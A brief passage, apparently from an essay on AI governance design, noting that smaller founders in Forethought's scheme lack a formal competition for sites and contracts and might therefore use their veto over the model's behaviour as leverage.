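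The gigafactory bidders can also seek a larger share through a formal competition designed for that purpose. The smaller founders in Forethought's design might have no comparable way to contest the award of sites and contracts, so they could be tempted to use their veto over the model's behaviour instead.
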